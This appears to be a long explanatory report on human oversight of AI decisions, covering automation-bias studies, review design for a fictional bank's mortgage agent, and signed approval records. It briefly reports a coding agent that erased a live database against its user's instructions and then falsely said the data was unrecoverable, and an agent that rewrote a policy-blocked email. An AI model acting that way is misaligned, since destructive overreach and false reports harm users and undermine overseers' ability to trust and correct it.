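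Even reviewers who open the file can be led to the wrong conclusion by a machine's suggestion. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to stop looking, when checking for oneself would have revealed an error.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each shown with a suggested rating. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

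Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a model from 2024. About 70% of participants chose to do so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors with error-free advice. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they resisted the errors better than untrained doctors would have.

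*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

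The physicians improved mainly because the AI corrected them. They did much less well at reviewing the AI's answers. The study's counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions and that the physicians' final answer was right in 31 of those (34%). The physicians had started with the right answer in 48 of the 92, but abandoned it in 17 of those 48.

Sources made this worse when they seemed to support a wrong answer. Physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI's mistake, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, but the difference is large. A bank officer might also give up a correct judgment if the agent attached a payslip to its refusal and she misread the payslip as supporting it.

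| Experiment | How often the system was wrong | How often people were right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's coding test | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| scalex.dev's game | About 34% of commands | About two-thirds |
| Mammograms, as *Augmentation or erosion?* describes them | 12 of 40 suggestions | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Chanda and colleagues' dermatology questions | 92 of 736 decisions | 34% |

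The radiologists faced errors almost as often as the game's players did but caught far fewer, so the frequency of errors can't be the whole explanation. The players expected threats, whereas the radiologists had reason to trust the system after ten correct suggestions.

Some studies report much smaller effects, partly because they calculate them differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI support, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice. But the 560 include cases in which the advice was right, so they must have followed more than 7% of the wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, although it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

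*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%. But the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, so pathologists had few bad suggestions to follow. By the study's strict definition, wrong AI advice did harm in 12 observations, or a tenth of those 120. An organisation with a very accurate system can therefore have a low rate of harm even if its reviewers catch few errors.

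People don't always defer to AI. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small experiment, mostly with nurses, in which participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they said they trusted them less than the correct ones. It contrasts this with an earlier study of 223 dermatologists, who mostly relied on their own judgment rather than on AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or similar biases in ten of them. In others, clinicians dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use AI at all.

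### When people and AI do better together

Doctors often do better with AI than without it, as in the dermatology study, but doctors using AI do better than the AI alone much less often. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that the system answered correctly in 87.5% of the decisions, so physicians who always accepted its answer would have been right more often than the 82.6% they achieved.

Trials of diagnosis with more open-ended cases support the same conclusion. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested ways for 70 clinicians to work with an AI system. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises this and earlier trials, reports that clinicians improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but that clinicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In one of the earlier trials, doctors with access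 to GPT-4 did not score significantly higher than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone did well. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and doctors would have fewer mistakes to correct with a stronger model.

The best evidence that people can add something to an algorithm's predictions comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which an algorithm supported workers who decided which reports to investigate. Admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk but did not follow the algorithm's predictions mechanically. The researchers also simulated the algorithm deciding alone, and concluded that workers and algorithm together would be both more efficient and fairer. The trial did not test this directly, because the algorithm did not decide alone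 for any group of families.

Child-welfare workers elsewhere also use such scores selectively. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and finds that they ignored middling risk scores and paid attention to extreme ones. This shows that the caseworkers used their own judgment, but not that their judgment was good.

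One likely reason for the better result is that a child-protection worker can know things about a family that the algorithm does not. A doctor in an experiment usually reads the same written case as the AI, so she has little to add unless she reasons better. The workers also made the decision themselves, using the score as one input, whereas an approver starts from a decision the system has already drafted. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for giving people an algorithm's advice than for having them approve its decisions. A credit officer who rings the employer about a payslip can similarly learn something the agent does not know, but one who only rereads the agent's summary has little to add, much like the doctor.

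Reviewers can also introduce errors. The bank's agent gets 380 applications a day right and 20 wrong. If the officers catch three of the 20 errors but wrongly overturn 1% of the correct recommendations, they add about four errors, and the bank makes more mistakes than it would have without them.

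## What does a reviewer need for the review to be meaningful?

A reviewer can correct a wrong decision only if she can change it, knows enough to see that it is wrong, can keep her mind on the work, and wants to get it right. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define effective oversight as meeting all four conditions, which they call causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and intentions that fit the role. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk.

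### How each condition can fail at the bank

An officer at the fictional bank lacks causal power if her reject button only sends the file back to the agent, which drafts the same refusal again. Sterz and colleagues call this a "pseudo-option", because she appears to influence the outcome but doesn't.

A reviewer lacks epistemic access if her screen shows the agent's summary, which gives an income of 1,400 euros a month, and she can't open the system that holds the payslip showing 2,400. She could overturn the refusal, but she would see no reason to do so.

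A reviewer's self-control depends on the job as well as on her character. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person can't help letting her mind wander. An officer on her 90th file of the day may also be unable to stay focused, however conscientious she is.

A loan reviewer's intentions may not fit the role if the bank judges her by how few of her borrowers default. Wrongly refused applicants never show up as defaults, so she has little reason to look for them. The EDPS describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. They were no more inclined to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. The EDPS also cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically sent debt notices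 to welfare recipients. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but their targets were based on volume, and many processed them without checking them properly.

An officer can meet all four conditions reasonably well and still miss errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The bank can use the four conditions to find what to fix, but it has to count errors to learn whether the fix worked.

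### What the bank has to provide

Reviewers need the authority to refuse a recommendation without being penalized. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the formal power to change the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues point out that even having to file a report after every override may lead a person to let errors through. If a bank officer has to write a paragraph to change a decision but only click to accept one, she will probably accept more often on a busy day. The bank could ask for one sentence in both cases.

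Reviewers also need to understand the work they are checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. The rate was 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For the bank, this suggests that knowing how to read a payslip matters more than being familiar with the software.

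Training can help if it includes the system's mistakes. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers real failures and cites research in which this reduced automation bias. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of the improvement. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, recommends that reviewers regularly do the task without the machine to keep their skill.

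How much time a review needs depends on the file. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles in which the debtor had not responded, which allowed the court to rule for the company claiming the debt. Court attorneys had about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averaged 55 pages. Trained research assistants who applied the same requirements took 14.1 minutes. They examined 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the company and found that it should have refused judgment outright in 4%. In 10% of cases, a different flaw should have reduced the sum awarded, and 32% needed corrected paperwork. The attorneys worked without AI, so a rushed review can go wrong even when the reviewer has no AI output to defer to.

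The officers need evidence that does not come only from the agent. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people helped an AI model by answering 122 questions on which it had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them. Seeing the model's preferred answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

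At the bank, independent evidence could be the payslip itself or a phone call to the employer. The agent can still help an officer find it. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and highlights the relevant passage in the original court papers. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those who worked alone. Because the trial compared the whole assistant with no AI, it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the highlighted passages and how much from the recommendations.

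An officer could also record her own view before she sees the agent's. Sterz and colleagues suggest this because a recommendation can act as an anchor, drawing a person's attention to the facts that agree with it. But the officer then can't save time by starting from the agent's summary.

Finally, the request for approval should state the action and its consequences. "Approve case 4471?" does neither. A better request would read: "Refuse a mortgage of 180,000 euros. Income used: 1,400 euros a month, from the March payslip. The letter goes out immediately." The officer then knows what she is about to do and which document to open to check the income.

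But a clear request does not guarantee a correct answer. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a long display of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not noticeably more accurate.

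### Does the reviewer need the agent's reasons?

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a person often can't be responsible for approving a recommendation without access to the reasons behind it. It starts from a common view in philosophy, that a person is directly responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing.

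In the paper's example, a human resources manager named Herbert uses hiring software that recommends rejecting April, a Black applicant. The software is biased against Black women, but a trustworthy body has accredited it and Herbert has no reason to suspect it. He follows the recommendation. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for the discrimination. He would have been responsible if the software had shown that her race and gender counted against her. Even a list of seemingly irrelevant factors, such as her university, hobbies and postcode, could have made him suspicious.

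In a second version, Herbert has read the applications himself and put April in his top three, but the software leaves her out. His reasons for including her are good but not conclusive. The software might be biased, or its output might reflect evidence that people with April's qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation of the output, Herbert can't tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he keeps her or drops her.

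Baum and colleagues conclude that a recommendation without reasons is pointless if it agrees with what the person already thought. They also conclude that if it disagrees and her own reasons are inconclusive, she can't decide responsibly between her view and the recommendation.

The first half of this dilemma seems too strong, because agreement between two independent judgments is informative. Suppose an officer working alone decides 90% of applications correctly, the agent decides 95% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 applications, they would agree on 860 and be correct on 855 of those, so the officer has good reason to be more confident when the agent agrees with her.

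The second half is more convincing. To know when to overrule the agent, the officer needs to learn something about the particular case, either from the agent's reasons or from evidence of her own. Baum and colleagues accept that she can sometimes go by track record instead. But in the same example, she and the agent disagree on 140 applications, and the agent is right about 95 of them. If she knows nothing else, her best policy is to defer to the agent every time. She then also defers in the 45 cases where she was right, so the bank gains nothing from her review.

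Baum and colleagues allow exceptions where the stakes are very low or there is too little time for a person to take over. They also require the explanation to give the information the system relied on. Language models have difficulty meeting this requirement because they can produce a fluent justification that has little to do with how they reached the answer.

Explanations may also persuade people to accept wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people eight hard science and maths problems with an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants, about 25 in each group, knew the subjects from school but generally could not solve the problems.

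| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer was correct | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. They also rated it the most helpful explanation for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. Only the format with arguments on both sides clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but the reduction was about seven judgments in a hundred, so the finding needs repeating with more people.

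Other experiments have produced mixed results on how much explanations help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to be meaningful. But *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a large benefit on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. People corrected 27.5% of the AI's mistakes when they saw only its answer and 47.5%, still less than half, when they also saw explanations written by a language model.

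The result may have been better because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check an explanation against the text. The participants in Palod and colleagues' study mostly had no way to check. If this is right, the bank should ask its agent for reasons that an officer can verify. For example, she can compare "income of 1,400 euros, March payslip, second line" with the payslip, but she has no way to verify "the applicant's profile suggests elevated risk."

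### Eighty hours of review in a 32-hour day

An officer might need 12 minutes per file to open the documents, form a view and sometimes ring an employer, which is less time than the research assistants needed for a debt case. At that rate, the bank's 400 daily files would take 80 hours. Four officers have 32 hours a day between them, enough for 160 files. The bank can hire more officers, review fewer files, or choose to review the files in which a mistake would do the most damage.

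To compare these options, suppose that an officer with 12 minutes catches half of the errors in the applications she reviews, and that 120 of the 400 applications are serious, meaning that a mistake could make someone lose a house or take on a large debt they can't repay. If the agent's 20 daily errors are spread evenly across the applications, six are in serious cases.

| Arrangement | Files nobody reviews | Wrong letters sent per day | Wrong letters in serious cases |
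|---|---|---|---|
| Ten officers review every file | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Four officers review 160 files at random | 240 | 16 | About 5 |
| Four officers review the 120 serious files and 40 others at random | 240 | 16 | 3 |

Hiring six more officers gets every file reviewed, but ten wrong letters still go out because the officers miss half the errors. Choosing files by severity doesn't reduce the total number of wrong letters compared with random selection. But it protects applicants in serious cases as well as ten officers would, with less than half the staff.

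The drawback is that most of the 280 applicants with less serious cases get no human review, and even a small loan may matter a lot to the applicant. Under the tests described earlier, refusals in those unreviewed cases would generally count as automated decisions, and the safeguards for such decisions would apply. The 40 random files do little to protect these applicants directly, but they let the bank see how the agent performs on cases that would otherwise go unreviewed.

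Reversibility matters as well as severity, because a serious mistake does less harm if someone can undo it. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, a paper on agents in regulated settings, Safin and Balta (2026) distinguish actions that are easy to reverse, such as saving a draft, from those that are hard to reverse, such as making a payment. They stress that this depends on the action and not on who authorised it, so a manager's signature on a payment does not make the money easier to recover.

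Safin and Balta describe six design tactics. Three of them change how much people are involved:

- At a checkpoint, the agent always stops for a person at a fixed step.
- With escalation, the agent stops only when it meets a case it can't handle reliably.
- With delegation, a specialised agent takes over a step from a person.

The other three limit what the agent can do:

- Tool provisioning means choosing which tools the agent has.
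- Tool fencing restricts how it can use them.
- Write staging holds its output as a draft until someone makes it final.

The bank could put a checkpoint on every serious application and fence the payment tool so that it rejects any transfer above 2,000 euros, whatever the agent attempts. A fence doesn't depend on a reviewer who might get tired, but it can't stop a wrong payment of 1,900 euros. A later section discusses whether the bank may approve all payments within the limit in advance.

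For small refusals, the bank could send a provisional decision that states the income figure the agent used and gives the applicant two weeks to correct it. She knows her own income, so she may spot a misread payslip faster than an officer would, but she is much less likely to report an error in her favour.

Escalation saves the most review time, but it suits some tasks better than others. Safin and Balta describe a public body whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. The designers considered having an expert confirm every email, but as the software became more accurate, they left this step out and sent an expert only the low-confidence cases. They could accept some mistakes because whoever receives a misdirected email can notice the error. Escalation is less suitable for a bank's agent that reads payslips. The agent may assign full confidence to a wrong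 figure, so no expert would see the case, and the applicant who is refused can't fix the mistake by forwarding an email.

Two agents with similar accuracy can also need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. At 400 files a day, that gap would be about 38 files, nearly a full day's work for one officer.

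The officers can also improve how the agent handles files they never see, if someone acts on what they find. Suppose they notice that the agent keeps misreading payslips from one payroll company. Fixing the agent removes the error from all 400 files and saves the officers from correcting it one file at a time. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and treat it as a separate layer from the review of individual outputs, with its own staff.

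### How to tell whether review works

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other part of the process. Such tests are uncommon even at the leading AI developers. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), AI systems do most of the monitoring of AI agents' research work at these companies, and less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety reviewers. Nobody had published a test of how many planted flaws those reviewers catch.

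Planted errors, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, give the most direct measure. Airport security already uses them. The EDPS describes software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. The bank could slip two altered files a week into each officer's queue and make sure no letter goes out on them. After a year, an officer would have seen about 100. If she caught 60, her true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. After a month, she would have seen only eight or nine, too few for the bank to estimate her catch rate well.

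The result also depends on which errors the bank plants, and planting only obvious ones will make reviewers look better at catching mistakes than they are. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed the hidden defect 75% of the time in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Dissanayake and colleagues included tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after such a failure, but only 1 of the 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect of such a warning can wear off quickly.

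Planted errors test only for mistakes someone anticipated. To find others, the bank can have a second officer re-decide a random sample of files without seeing the agent's recommendation or the first officer's decision. Careful reviewers also make mistakes, which is why Worledge and colleagues had three research assistants assess each court case and took the majority view. On one requirement, the assistants' individual judgments agreed only 88% of the time. The sample should include every kind of outcome. The audit covered only cases the court had granted, 188 in all, so it could not show how often the court wrongly refused a company's claim.

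Re-review can catch errors only after the letter has gone out. The EDPS adds that a sample can miss errors that affect a small group. The bank may therefore need to sample more heavily from groups such as self-employed applicants, whose income is harder to read from documents.

Time per case can show that a review didn't happen, as with the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each claim, but it is less useful for recognising a good review. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. However, they may have spent some of the extra time fixing the defect after they found it.

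Counting clicks and keystrokes could be misleading. When participants caught the defect, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% when they missed it, probably because they were reading and thinking. Asking reviewers how sure they are doesn't help much either. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

Override rates are the easiest measure to collect, but they are easily misread. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure doesn't show whether the other 5% were the cases in which the recommendation was wrong.

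Suppose two bank officers each review 100 decisions by an AI agent, five of which are wrong, and each officer changes five. One officer changes the five wrong decisions, leaving no errors, while the other changes five correct ones, leaving ten errors. Both have an override rate of 5%, the same as the agent's error rate.

An override rate of zero can be more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. At the bank, an officer who reviews 40 files a day would see about ten errors a week, so a week with no overrides would be strong evidence that she is not reviewing. A low count proves little when the agent rarely errs.

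If the bank included changed decisions in the blind re-review, it would learn how many of the changes were right, which the override rate alone can't show. The planted files would let it estimate how many errors the officers missed.

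## How is a decision traced to the person who approved it?

Suppose the fictional bank refuses an applicant in April and the applicant complains in December. The bank has to find out which officer approved the refusal, what she saw on her screen, and whether the letter sent was the one she approved. A name in a database isn't enough. Some of Chase's bankruptcy notices carried the names of people who had already left the company.

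The bank can answer these questions only if its system collected the evidence at the time. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture for computing students, describes a case in which no system did. In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit erased a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The agent then falsely reported that the data could not be restored. No one had seen the exact command before it ran, and the agent's own account was the only record of what had happened.

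### From proposal to record

The lecture recommends a fixed sequence for any action with serious effects outside the system. At the bank, refusing a mortgage of 180,000 euros would go like this:

1. The agent writes down exactly what it proposes to do: send this letter to this applicant about this loan, provided no new documents have arrived.
2. The system shows the officer the proposal and the evidence for it.
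3. The system checks who she is and whether her job allows her to refuse a mortgage.
4. She signs the proposal.
5. Just before acting, the system checks that the letter, the recipient and the file are still the same, and that the approval is unused and has not expired.
6. The system sends the letter.
7. The system records the result.

The first step matters because a vague request lets the agent decide what to do. If the officer approved "deal with case 4471", the agent would settle the details afterwards, and her signature would cover whatever it chose.

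The third step checks both the approver's identity and their authority to make the decision. A bank can be certain of a trainee's identity, but she may still have no power to refuse a mortgage. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking who may authorise a transaction, has a rule that approval cannot make up for a lack of authority. It also grades identity checks by how hard they are to defeat, and doesn't normally count a code sent by text message as strong.

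In the lecture's example, an approval expires after 15 minutes. If the approver is unavailable, the system has to stop rather than treat her silence as permission. The final record should be based on evidence other than the agent's report, as the Replit case shows. For the letter, that evidence could be the mail system's confirmation.

### How a signature covers one version of a letter

The officer signs what she sees on a screen, but the system stores and sends a file, which somebody could edit after she signs. A cryptographic digest, a short string that a program computes from the file's contents, ties her signature to one version of the file. A crude digest might add up the digits in the file. It would detect a change in income from 1,400 euros to 2,400, because the sum would rise from 5 to 6, but it would miss a change to 4,100, which also gives 5. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns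 a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and the method's designers intended it to be infeasible to find two files that produce the same string.

The officer's device signs the digest with a secret key. An auditor can later recompute the digest from the stored letter and compare it with the signed one. If they match, this is the letter she approved. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for identifying AI agents, the approver signs with a passkey, a login key stored on her phone or laptop. The design records separately whether the agent was acting within its general mandate and whether a person approved the specific action, so nobody can later present the general mandate as approval of that action.

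Suppose the officer approves the refusal, and a minute later the agent adds to the letter that the applicant may not reapply for two years. If the system has stored only "case 4471: approved", it sends the new letter under the old approval, and the log shows that she approved a sentence she never saw. If the system has stored a digest of the approved letter, the new letter doesn't match, and the system has to request her approval again. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which applies this method to coding agents, treats an approval as void once the code changes, even if the name of the proposed change stays the same.

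Checking the letter's digest doesn't reveal a change in the facts behind the letter. If the applicant uploads a corrected payslip at 10:13, the letter stays the same and the digest still matches, but the officer might no longer want to refuse. The system catches this only if the proposal listed "no new documents have arrived" as a condition. In the lecture's example, a program that publishes a make-up quiz checks just before publishing that no student has attempted the quiz and that it isn't already public.

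Strict matching also adds review time, since even a corrected spelling mistake requires a new approval. The bank could leave harmless details out of the digest, but somebody would have to decide in advance which details are harmless.

### Two proposals that are not standards

The bank may also need to link an approval to an event in another organization's system, such as a payment. *The NOA Action Digest* (Toraman, 2026) proposes doing this with a digest computed from ten items, including a digest of the approval record, the action's name, a digest of the action's details, and a random number used only once. The software arranges the items in a standard order and computes their SHA-256 digest. It then adds a fixed label, to distinguish the result from other kinds of digest, and computes SHA-256 again. The bank could put the result in a payment's reference field. An auditor with the approval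 records could then recompute it and find the payment for each approval.

The random number gives each payment attempt a different digest, so if a payment fails and the bank tries again, nobody can pass off the old approval as approval for the new attempt. It also protects privacy. Without it, an outsider who saw the reference could guess likely amounts and recipients, compute a digest for each guess, and see which one matched.

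Toraman's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Internet-Drafts are not standards and are valid for at most six months. This one expires on 15 February 2027. According to its notice, readers should cite Internet-Drafts only as "work in progress".

According to the draft, matching digests show that two records refer to the same approved action, but not that anyone carried it out. The system that runs the approval gate, not the approver, signs the record, so the signature doesn't prove who approved the action. Anyone who can read the system's key can produce records that look genuine. Toraman works for NordenSoft, which publishes software for the format, and acknowledges that this software keeps one of its signing keys inside the process that the key is supposed to protect.

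*Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records* (Schrock, 2026), another Internet-Draft with no official standing, sets rules for what counts as evidence of approval. It lists eleven current documents on agents, most of them proposed record formats, that have a place for a human approval but don't define what goes there. Under the draft's rules, a field that only states that a human approved the action is not evidence. The record needs either the approver's own signature or the digest of a separate approval document, and the link is invalid if the approval was for a different action.

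### A record for a refused mortgage

A signature alone would tell the bank who approved the letter, but not what she had to go on. A fuller record for the refused mortgage might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Send a letter refusing the application |
| Object | Case 4471, mortgage of 180,000 euros; letter version 3 and its digest |
| Evidence shown | Agent's summary, with an income of 1,400 euros a month; March payslip available but not opened |
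| AI system | Agent release 7.2, with the versions of its language model and instructions |
| Policy | Lending rules, version 12 |
| Approver | A. Novak, staff number 0172 |
| Role | Credit officer, authorised to refuse applications of any size |
| Meaning of signature | Approval of the refusal |
| Signed | 14 April 2026, 10:12 |
| Expiry | 10:27, or on first use |
| Checks before sending | Letter unchanged; no new documents |
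| Outcome | Letter sent at 10:13; confirmation number from the mail system |

With this record, the bank can answer the December complaint. The payslip shows 2,400 euros, the agent's summary gave 1,400, and the officer did not open the payslip. If the bank had kept only the officer's name, the time and the outcome, it would know whom to ask, but the officer would have to remember one of about 100 cases she handled that day.

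*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents as they act, requires many of the same fields. It also requires a record when the system blocks or postpones an action. A signed refusal proves that a named person said no. But if the bank finds no approval on file, the officer may never have approved the letter, or the system may have lost the record. Schrock therefore counts a missing approval as evidence only if somebody signs a statement of where and when they searched for it.

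A decision log should also include failed attempts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the message, and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the log holds only the final email and its approval, an auditor can't tell whether the agent fixed a problem or found a way around the rule.

Nian and colleagues point out that an auditor who checks a rule against a record can find that somebody followed the rule, that somebody broke it, or that the record doesn't show which. One missing field can lead to the third result, even in a very large log. Suppose the bank requires officers to open the payslip before refusing anyone for low income. If the system doesn't log which documents they open, the bank can collect 100,000 records in a year and still not know whether anyone followed the rule.

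An auditor also needs to know that nobody has altered the log. Nian and colleagues rank four levels of protection. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry undetected. At the second, people can add entries but can't delete or reorder old ones. At the third, each entry contains a digest of the one before, so changing an entry breaks its link to the next. An insider who controls the whole log could still recompute every later digest. This is one reason for the fourth level, where digital signatures let an outsider check the log without trusting the bank's system. In their test, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record typically added only 8.3 milliseconds.

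### What American drug makers' signatures must show

Regulators dealt with many of these problems long before AI agents. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a rule on electronic records and signatures, 21 CFR Part 11, since 1997. It covers electronic records that FDA regulations require, such as a drug maker's production records. It wouldn't apply to the bank, but it is an example of a mature rule on attribution.

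*Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997) requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. This information must appear wherever people read the record, including on a printout. Stating the meaning prevents a later dispute over whether, for example, a chemist approved a report or only confirmed that she wrote it. It also allows several people to sign the same record for different purposes.

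The signature must be linked to its record so that nobody can cut it out, copy it or move it to another record "by ordinary means". The rule doesn't prescribe a technique. A digest would satisfy it, and a database that prevents users from separating the signature from the record might too. Each signature must belong to one person, and nobody else may ever reuse it. The organisation must verify that person's identity before issuing the signature. New documents at Chase carried former employees' names, which could not have happened at a company that followed these provisions.

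Part 11 also requires a signature that doesn't rely on biometrics, such as a fingerprint, to have at least two components, such as a user name and a password. Someone who signs several records during one continuous period of controlled access must use all the components for the first record and at least one that only she can use for each later record. For example, she might sign 100 records in one session by entering her user name and password once and then only her password 99 times. If the session ends, she must use all the components again for the next record.

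When someone signs 100 records in one session, only part of the login carries over from one record to the next. Each record still needs its own signature, with its own time and meaning, so the signer can refuse to sign the 57th without affecting the others. At Cigna, by contrast, former employees said doctors signed denials in batches with a single click.

The rule also requires the computer to keep a time-stamped record of every change without hiding the earlier version, and to check that the signer has authority. The company must have written policies that hold people responsible for whatever they do under their signatures. Only the owner of a signature may use it, so a manager who gave an AI agent her password to sign for her would break the rule.

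Part 11 doesn't set a minimum time for reading a record. Its signature requirements concern who signed, not how carefully, so the man at Ally who signed 400 affidavits a day could have met them.

### When one agent hands work to another

So far, a single agent has prepared the case, but several might share the work. The bank's main agent might pass the payslip to a second agent that reads documents and returns "1,400", and a third might use that figure to draft the refusal. Each has its own valid login and leaves a log. But if the document reader's log records only that it read a payslip at 10:04, nobody can tell which applicant's case this was for or who requested it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this an "attribution gap", because the system records which agent made each call but can't connect the call to a task that a person authorised.

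Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu encountered this problem in a working system for American consumer credit. Their paper, *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), describes agents that checked new customers' identities. One agent coordinated four others, which verified identity documents, fetched credit bureau data, checked which payment rules applied, and decided whether the applicant needed further verification. About four in five cases finished the same day without a human reviewer, and the rest went to people.

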